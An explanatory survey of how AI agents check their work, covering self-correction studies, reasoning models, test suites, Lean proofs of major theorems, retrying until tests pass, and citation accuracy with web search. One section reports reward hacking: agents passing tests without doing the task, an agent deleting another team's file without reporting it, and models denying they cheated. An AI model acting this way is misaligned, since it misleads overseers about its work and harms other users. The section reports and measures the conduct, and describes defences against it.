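A model may change its answer even when nobody points out a problem. In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged every answer, right or wrong, with one of five follow-up questions. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed an average of 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. A plain "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8 points. Adding "I don't think so" before the question increased the drop to 23 points.

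Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its answers were right initially, so changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. Changing wrong answers could have raised it by at most 3.5 points, if every new answer had been right.

Laban and colleagues attribute the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with what a user seems to think. In a conversation, a user's doubt often means that something is wrong. A scaffold that sends the prompt "Are you sure?" after every answer gives the same signal whether or not there is a mistake.

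This weakness now varies widely between models. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four leading models on 200 reasoning and maths questions. Some abandoned right answers while others mostly kept them, and first-answer accuracy did not explain the difference. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten models on questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to between 5% and 12% of challenges, depending on the type of question. Claude Sonnet 5 and three others gave way to between 57% and 78%, even on plainly visible details. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer model will keep a right answer when a prompt casts doubt on it.

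### When a model can judge its own work

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024. They counted an improvement as self-correction only if the first answer was the best the model could give with the same information. By that standard, they found no major study in which a prompted model had corrected itself on general tasks. Models could usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves because they could not tell which answers were wrong.

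The survey identifies three conditions under which self-correction does work:

- The answer is much easier to check than to find. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside, such as the result of running a program.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or make corrections, often with more than 100,000 examples.

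Newer experiments support the condition that answers be easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One task was SAT, which asks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answer wrong, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

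The same procedure barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on multiple-choice problems from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Across the BBEH tasks, the average gain tended to be larger where the answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). In the word game Codenames, where a clue has no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

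Review improved the pooled results of the five models on every benchmark, so the claim in the 2023 paper's title no longer holds as a general rule. But Zhang found that review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ and 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Stav and colleagues also did not compare review with voting, so their gains might shrink or vanish against a vote with the same number of calls.

Some other reported gains may have the flaw that Kamoi and colleagues described. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one review method raised the average score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 19% to 41%. GPQA normally offers four choices, so guessing would score about 25%, and a starting score of 19% suggests something was wrong with the first attempt. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most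 tasks while taking more time.

### Checking inside a reasoning model

A reasoning model can review its work before it gives an answer. Its chain of thought often contains a word such as "Wait" followed by another attempt at a step. Developers encourage this by rewarding correct final answers regardless of earlier mistakes, or by training on chains of thought that contain corrections.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training often corrected the error in the user's message but left the identical error in their own reply. On average, their accuracy was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in their own reply. Reasoning models showed little or no such gap.

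A possible explanation lies in the training data. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, while in two large sets written by reasoning models it contained 30 and 170. DeepSeek-V3 could already correct these errors but needed a cue to do so. Adding "Wait" after the planted error raised its accuracy from 57% to 90%, almost equal to that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

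However, planted errors are easier to catch than most real ones. Models often can't recognise errors they have made themselves. When Tsui presented such errors to the models as the user's, they caught only 4% to 11%.

Reasoning models gain little from checking a finished answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined the chains of thought of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and tracked whether later checks changed it. More than 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

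These figures leave out corrections that a model makes before its first complete answer, and most of the useful checking may happen then. Kang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained two smaller models on worked solutions. Training on solutions with six successive answers made the models about 4 points more accurate than training on solutions that stopped at the first. Nearly all of the improvement was in the models' first answers, and later checks contributed only 0.3 points.

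A visible change of approach does not guarantee progress either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million chains of thought, mostly from small models. About 6% contained a clear change of strategy. On maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it did not. Harder problems may prompt more changes, which would explain part of the difference, but comparing attempts at the same problem still left a gap of 6 to 8 points.

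When they instead made the same model reconsider every answer, its maths score rose from 32% to 41%. Judging by the counts of changed answers, it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would have lost accuracy.

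Longer reasoning can also entrench a mistake. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on visual puzzles solved by clicking and dragging. As they reasoned, models with downloadable weights rarely corrected a wrong belief they had formed early on, and more often invented evidence for it. In the open-ended task of *Illusions of reflection* (2025), a second attempt after reflection usually improved the score, but 85% of these attempts repeated the same kind of failure. The reasoning models gained no more than the others.

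### The baseline an agent has to beat

The 2023 finding still holds, but in fewer cases. Models can now improve some answers by rereading them, especially answers they can check line by line. When checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, a review still helps little and may make the answer worse, especially if the model is usually right the first time.

Reviewing only the doubtful answers can reduce the harm. Zhang trained a classifier to select answers for revision, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, but revising only the selected answers raised it to 86%. The method is not yet dependable. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised another model's accuracy from 56% to 84%, while using the classifier left it at 56%. Training such a classifier also requires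 questions with known answers.

Many early agents were designed partly around the idea that a model should criticise its own draft, and researchers often compared them with models that answered directly. Models trained to reason now do much of this self-criticism in a single pass, which raises the standard for judging agents. Tsui's result with "Wait" shows that the old comparison could mislead, because adding that one word produced a gain that researchers might have credited to a more elaborate scaffold.

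The single-pass baseline for an agent, whether one answer or a vote over several, should therefore come from a reasoning model that can generate as much reasoning as the agent does. If the loop only adds a request to check the answer, the maths results suggest an improvement of a few points at most.

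## Checking by running things: calculators, code, tests and proof checkers

A calculator, a Python interpreter, a set of tests or a proof checker gives a model a result that outside software has computed by fixed rules, regardless of how plausible the model's answer sounds. The model cannot get such a result by rereading its own answer.

Passing some checks is stronger evidence that work is correct than passing others. A check gives a false pass when it accepts wrong work and a false alarm when it rejects correct work. The table lists the checks from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

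| Check | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The arithmetic is right for one expression | The choice of expression |
| Program that runs to the end | The computer carried out every instruction without an error | The instructions |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Every other input, and the tests themselves |
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the axioms in every case | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |

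Researchers built agents around such checks early on. In *CRITIC* (2023), Gou, Shao and colleagues had a model draft an answer, check it with a search engine or a Python interpreter, criticize it based on the results and revise it. Criticism without the tools helped little. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues had models explain their own code and repair it. Accuracy rose by up to 12 points on tasks that came with tests the model could run, but by only 2 to 3 points on a set of database queries without tests. The tasks differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that models need reliable external feedback.

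### One correction with each check

Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a car that travels 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. The model enters `120 / (60/30 + 60/60` without the closing bracket, and the calculator returns a syntax error. The model adds the bracket and gets the right answer, 40 km/h. If it had entered `(30 + 60) / 2` instead, it would have received 45 and no error. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula is wrong because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed.

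A program can fail in more ways than a single expression, so its error messages reveal more mistakes. Suppose a model is asked to total a sales file. It writes a program that adds up the last column, and Python stops with an error because it can't convert the text "1,200" to a number. The model changes the program to delete the commas, and the second version runs. But the last row of the file is itself a grand total, so the program prints twice the true figure without raising an error.

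A test can catch a bug if someone knows what the output should be. Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises leap years and supplies three tests: 2023 is not a leap year, 2024 is, and 1900 is not. The model's first version accepts every year divisible by four. The third test fails, and its output shows the year 1900, the expected answer and the actual one. The model adds an exception for years divisible by 100, and all three tests pass. The function is still wrong about 2000, because years divisible by 400 are leap years.

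A proof checker covers the cases nobody thought to test. Suppose an agent has to prove that if a is positive and ab = ac, then b = c. Its first proof cancels a from both sides. The checker's cancellation rule applies only when a is not zero, so the checker rejects the proof and reports that a ≠ 0 still has to be proved. The agent adds a line deriving this from the assumption that a is positive, and the checker accepts the proof, which establishes the result for all such numbers.

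### Why an accepted proof step cannot be wrong

The checker in most current projects is Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, reports that Lean verifies every detail of a proof, down to the basic axioms of mathematics. An agent can find its proof by any method, including guessing, copying a textbook or trying hundreds of variants, but it must submit a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules, and the model cannot influence this check. Unless the kernel has a bug, every step it accepts is a valid inference, however unreliable the model that wrote it.

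This removes the main obstacle to very long runs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the check had accepted a faulty proof for one theorem in 1,000, the finished work would contain about 30 of them, and the chance that it contained none would be less than one in a trillion. When Lean rejects a faulty attempt, the agent has to spend time trying again, but the faulty attempt can't become part of the finished proof.

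Anthropic's agents have now produced that proof twice. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second run, in which a team of 1,000 agents worked with general-purpose tools and no researcher directing them. Between the two runs, the company Axiom Math completed a larger project on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom, 2026). The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

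| | Fermat, September 2026 | Classification, October 2026 | Fermat, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Human direction | One researcher | Axiom's engineers and mathematicians | None during the run |

The November run was easier than a fresh start because its agents received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas that the September agents had already proved. Even if Lean catches every wrong proof, it can't ensure that agents finish a correct one. Martin reports that Claude's early attempts at the theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which of those still needed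 a proof.

These are still the best examples of agents reliably doing what a single pass could not. No model can write 13 million correct lines in one go, and without the checker nobody could have trusted the result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, confirmed the September proof in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). He compiled the code himself and ran Comparator, a tool that compares the proved statement with a trusted copy and checks for forbidden extra axioms. He thinks the work adds essentially nothing to mathematics, since it follows the published argument, but is significant because it shows how much material agents can now formalise.

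In the classification project, translating the literature into Lean exposed many small errors, such as misprints and missing assumptions, and 34 more serious departures from the published record that needed to be resolved. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification relies on. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in a 1986 proof was false, and the group PSL₂(49) was a counterexample. Human readers had left the faulty argument in the literature for forty years. Repairing it required a new theorem, which Axiom proved with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification.

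### What the proof checker leaves open

Lean checks whether a statement follows from the axioms, but it can't determine whether the statement is the one people had in mind. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative values. If an agent represents a bank balance as a natural number, it can easily write a valid proof that no account is ever overdrawn, even though real accounts can be.

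The risk grows with the number of definitions behind a statement. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can compare the Lean version with the familiar one in a minute. The classification mentions sixteen infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, each with its own construction. If one definition were wrong, Lean would accept a proof of a different theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations in the project, but people need to inspect only the final statement and the definitions it uses. If an agent misstates an intermediate lemma, the lemma is either useless or still contributes something true, and the kernel accepts the final theorem only if it follows.

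Even those definitions may be in doubt when the source material is scattered across many publications. A team led from Tsinghua University has formalised four of the theorems behind the classification, in about 994,000 lines of code. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, lists faithfulness to the original text as one of the project's four main difficulties. Two classic sources used conflicting definitions, which the system had to reconcile. In doubtful cases, it pauses and refers the question to a person.

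Few everyday tasks have a formal statement. We can precisely define a correct sorting program, but not a useful market report or a fair response to a complaint. For most work, agents must rely on the weaker checks, which constrain only the part of the answer that the software computes.

### Better answers, weaker reasoning

A code interpreter can change how a model solves a problem, sometimes for the worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied this in *From Proof to Program*. They collected 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient, kept 1,000 for evaluation and used the rest for training. Seven models answered the evaluation problems with and without a code interpreter. When they had the interpreter, the models decided when to use it.

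One study looked for "tool-induced myopia", in which a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The model may test many cases by program and treat the result as a general rule. For example, a program that tests n² + n + 41 for every whole number n from 0 to 39 finds only primes, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

To compare the reasoning separately from the answers, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues considered only solutions with a correct final answer. They had GPT-5 pick which of two solutions, one with the tool and one without, contained fewer errors. The last column of the table shows how often it picked the solution without the tool.

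| Model | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Judge preferred no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

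Two other measures showed the same pattern. Solutions written without the tool left out an average of 46.2% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 48.8% for those written with it. A separate model trained to grade individual steps gave average scores of 76.7% without the tool and 71.1% with it. With the tool, arithmetic mistakes became rarer, but unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions became more common.

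Most of the gain in accuracy came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, while the other five models gained only 1.3 points on average. These two were also the only models whose tool-assisted solutions the judge preferred. So the models that benefited most did not clearly reason worse with tools, although both skipped more steps and received lower step scores. The study is good evidence that a correct answer can conceal a weaker argument, but it doesn't show that tools weaken every model's reasoning.

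The judge's preference for the version without the tool generally grew as models made more tool calls, from up to three per solution to twelve or more, and the share of missing steps rose. Harder problems probably prompt more calls, so the trend doesn't prove that each extra call weakens the reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read the ten solutions per model that their measures marked as most suspicious, and found tool-induced myopia in 54% of them. The overall rate should be lower, since these were the worst cases.

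Two remedies were tested on GPT-4.1. When the model was told to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred its solutions to the ordinary tool-assisted ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost back to the level without the tool. When the model was instead trained on pairs of better and worse solutions, the judge preferred its solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%.

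For someone who wants only a number, the interpreter helped on average, but someone who needs a proof, or who plans to apply the same argument to another case, may get less from the system with the interpreter, even though it is more accurate.

### When code runs but the result is wrong

The mathematics study had an answer key for checking final answers, but scientific work often has none, and a wrong curve can look just like a right one. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) studied this problem using fourteen calculations in CAMB, a standard program for predicting patterns in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They compared three set-ups, all based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and ran each ten times per task.

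When the model wrote a program in a single pass, without being able to run it, only 9% of attempts produced a usable output file. The agent CMBAgent, which could take up to 50 rounds, produced a usable file in 62% of attempts. But its average score was 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines correct settings with correct numbers. In about 47% of its attempts, the program ran with mostly correct settings but computed the wrong result. When the agent could also consult CAMB's documentation, it produced usable files in 96% of attempts and its average score rose to 0.85.

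The loop therefore made far more programs run, but it was the documentation that made most of the numbers right. This is to be expected because a crash produces a message that the model can act on, while a curve with the wrong height produces none. Even with the documentation, the agent failed almost completely on two tasks. In one, most attempts left out a single setting, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

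Rawat and Flek then gave a more elaborate version of the agent four research problems, with up to five retries for each step. One problem was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy from the galaxy's rotation. The masses from the five runs differed by a factor of up to about 800, and none was close to the published value. The agent never reported that a result was physically implausible. Another problem was to find the universe's expansion rate from supernova data that cannot determine it. The agent returned a figure that only reflected the range it had assumed at the start, and presented it as a measurement. Retries could not help with either problem because they were triggered by crashes, and nothing had crashed.

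GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, so these failure rates are out of date. A stronger model would know more of the conventions and make fewer such mistakes, but a successful execution still wouldn't reveal the remaining ones.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Tests catch wrong results, so a model can generate programs until one passes. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this strategy's accuracy has an upper limit whenever the tests can pass an incorrect program. More attempts raise the chance that some program will pass, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

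Suppose a model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests, which accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. On a moderate problem, the model writes a correct program 20% of the time. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing a correct program that passes and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that passes (10% of the remaining 80%). However many attempts it takes, the accepted program is correct with probability 20/28, or 71%. On a hard problem, where the model is correct 1% of the time, those chances are 1% and 9.9%, so the accepted program is correct only 9% of the time.

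| Problem | Attempts allowed | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Moderate | 5 | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| Moderate | Unlimited | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Hard | 1 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Hard | 5 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Hard | Unlimited | 9% | 91% | 0% |

On the hard problem, retrying mostly replaces programs that fail the tests with wrong programs that pass them. If half of the problems are moderate and half hard, 54% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are right. With unlimited attempts, the figure falls to 40%, because the problems that need many attempts are mostly hard ones. A program that first passes on the fiftieth attempt is therefore less likely to be right than one that passes on the first.

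Retrying can still be worthwhile. In the mixed set, it raises the share of problems that end with a correct program from about 10% to 40%. But it also raises the share that end with a wrong program that was accepted from 9% to 60%, which matters if those programs are used. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program is worse than none, the best number of attempts can be below ten.

They also compared models on two sets of short programming problems, using more thorough tests to find incorrect programs that had passed the original tests. Weaker models produced more of these false passes. When the gap in ability was large enough, a weak model could not match a strong model's single-attempt accuracy, however many programs it generated.

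The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. An agent that reads the error message from a failed test before trying again may do better, because the message can help it find the mistake, as it did with the year 1900. It may also do worse, by fitting the program to the tests it has seen.

A patch can pass its tests and still not be good enough for a real project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the reviewers' decisions. Their objections included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem. The tests therefore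 overstated how much of the work was finished. The agents may still have been able to finish it, since they had no chance to revise their patches after review, as human programmers normally do.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The wrong programs so far have passed their tests by accident, but an agent can also write code just to pass the tests. A leap-year function that simply lists 1900, 2023 and 2024 with the expected answers passes all three tests and is useless for any other year. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Unlike an ordinary coding mistake, reward hacking becomes more likely as the agent gets better at finding weaknesses in the test.

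Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

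*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only free space would have passed the run. Gray Swan designs its scenarios to test whether agents will cheat, so its percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat in normal use.

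The wording of the task may also affect whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could have seen another agent cheat.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Human inspection and review by another model can also miss cheating. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

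Developers can also keep the check out of the agent's control, such as by holding back some tests and blocking changes to the rest. The theorem given to a proof checker needs the same protection, because an agent that can rewrite it can replace it with an easier one. In the November run on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents could choose their own methods, but Anthropic supplied the 60 statements and the definitions they used, and a grader checked each submitted proof.

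## Checking facts against sources: web search and citations

Tests and proof checkers can check only what software can compute, which excludes facts such as what a court decided or what dose a medical guideline recommends. For these, an agent has to find a document that contains the answer, usually by searching the web, and then cite it so that readers can check the claim. A citation alone is weak evidence, because the model may have generated it the same way it generated the claim and can get either one wrong.

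### From the search to the citation

Suppose someone asks an agent at what age a country's health service starts screening for bowel cancer. The agent can make a different kind of error at each stage: writing a query, choosing one of the results, reading some or all of the page, writing a sentence and attaching a citation.

| Stage | Example of an error | What a reader finds at the cited address |
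|---|---|---|
| Query | The query leaves out the country | A real page with the right age for another country |
| Choice of page | The agent picks a news story about an old proposal | A real page that matches the answer but is out of date |
| Reading | The tool returns only the start of a long PDF, and the age is in a table near the end | A real document with a different age |
| Writing | "May be offered from 45" becomes "is offered from 45" | A real page with a weaker statement |
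| Citing | The model makes up a likely-looking address | An error message |

If an agent relies on an outdated news story, its claim can match the cited source and still be wrong, so comparing the two can't show that the source is right. Models also sometimes write something true and attach an invented source to it.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) mentions earlier research on systems that answer from retrieved documents, which found that up to 57% of citations were to sources the model had found to fit an answer it had already generated.

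*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of citation failure. A reference failure means that the cited source does not exist or that its details, such as the year or page number, are wrong. A content failure means that the source does not fully support the claim. A claim with either failure counts as a hallucination, a plausible statement without support.

One of their examples concerns SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The citation was correct, but the questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught this error.

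An agent can also go wrong by not searching. In a separate experiment without search, Fan and colleagues asked models about fictitious artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer when the item was fictitious, but were more likely to give a wrong answer when it was real and obscure, which is where a search would help most. Fan and colleagues suggest that the few traces an obscure item leaves in the training data are enough to encourage a guess.

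### Short questions and long answers

With web search, language models can correctly answer nearly all questions that have one short, undisputed answer. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, according to Fan and colleagues. About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so a better system could score only slightly higher.

Google's FACTS benchmark includes one test of short factual questions that models answer from memory and another that they answer with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for three models of 2025:

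| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The gap between the best and worst of the three shrinks from 46 points to 11, so a model that recalls few facts can close most of it by looking them up. But the two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns is only a rough guide to what search adds. Hacks/Hackers also advises some scepticism because Google designed the benchmark and has the top-scoring model.

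A long answer is harder to get right than a short one because it contains many claims, and one weak claim can mislead a reader even if the rest are sound. If each claim in a 20-claim report has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole report has only a 36% chance of being right. The claims in a long answer also tend to be more detailed. A short answer such as a date often appears on many pages and in the preview text of search results, while the details of a study's method may appear only in the study itself.

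### What search changed in HalluHard

HalluHard tests long answers using 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research topics and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and writes follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. All questions except those on programming come with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

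To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three citation subjects and checked five random claims from each answer. An automatic judge searched for the cited source, read the full text where possible, including PDFs, and compared it with the claim. In programming, where models rarely cite sources, the judge checked for invented packages, imports and function calls, and failed the whole answer if it found any.

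The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or of answers in the case of programming.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
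| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The improvement was largest in research and medicine, where both models did worst without search. Reasoning helped much less. It lowered GPT-5.2's average failure rate by 5 points from 58.8%, and adding search lowered it by another 16. This fits the argument that a model can't supply missing evidence by thinking longer. In law, however, reasoning alone lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate from 46.4% to 33.5%, and search did not lower it further.

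In two cases the failure rate was higher with search, by 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in law. Both increases could easily be chance. The programming rates come from 600 answers each, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points. In law, GPT-5.2's failure rate without search rose by 4.7 points when its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, then fell by 7.8 points at high effort. It is safer to conclude that search didn't help in these two cases than that it did harm.

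The failures that remained were mostly of one kind. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted the two kinds separately (in percent of claims):

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

With search, more than nine in ten references were real and correctly described, but many were attached to claims that went beyond what the source contained. The overall failure rates imply that, among claims with a correct reference, search reduced the unsupported share from 74% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2.

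Part of the reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can cite it correctly and still guess at the details. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and they think this probably explains the difference between the two. If so, Claude's lower rate comes partly from choosing sources that are easier to read.

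The scoring counts a claim as a failure if its source supports it only in part, or if the claim is true but its citation has the wrong year. A 30% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false. The judge also made mistakes, which matter more for content than for references.

In conversations on research questions without search, models also repeated between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references from their first answer in later ones, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning. Failure rates tended to rise from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower than the opening ones.

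These results show the effect of giving a model access to search. They don't show whether an agent that chooses its own searches does better than a pipeline with a fixed search step, because HalluHard doesn't include such a pipeline. All the models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. The contrast between reference and content failures is likely to last longer than the percentages, because a better search engine finds more real pages but doesn't ensure that a model reads them.

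### When the retrieved text misleads

Search can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let g be the chance that the agent finds a page with the right answer, and r the chance that it answers correctly from such a page. Let m be the chance that it answers correctly after reading a page that is irrelevant or wrong. Then

accuracy with search = g·r + (1 − g)·m

Suppose that g is 90% and r is 98%. The effect of search then depends on what the model already knows:

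| Question | Right from memory | Right after a bad page (m) | Right with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 20% | 10% | 89% |
| Familiar | 95% | 50% | 93% |

On the familiar question, search lowers accuracy by 2 points because a bad page sometimes leads the model to give a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly from memory. The same tradeoff arises when a model reviews its own work.

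An irrelevant page wastes a step, but the agent can recover by searching again. A misleading page is worse because it seems to settle the question. In that case, the value of m depends on how readily the model accepts outside text. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar review earlier findings that models readily accept a coherent text even when it contradicts what they learned in training. Models also tend to prefer information backed by institutions, but repetition by less credible sources can reverse this preference. This is a particular risk on the web, where many pages contain text copied from other pages and an agent can easily mistake copies of one error for independent confirmation.

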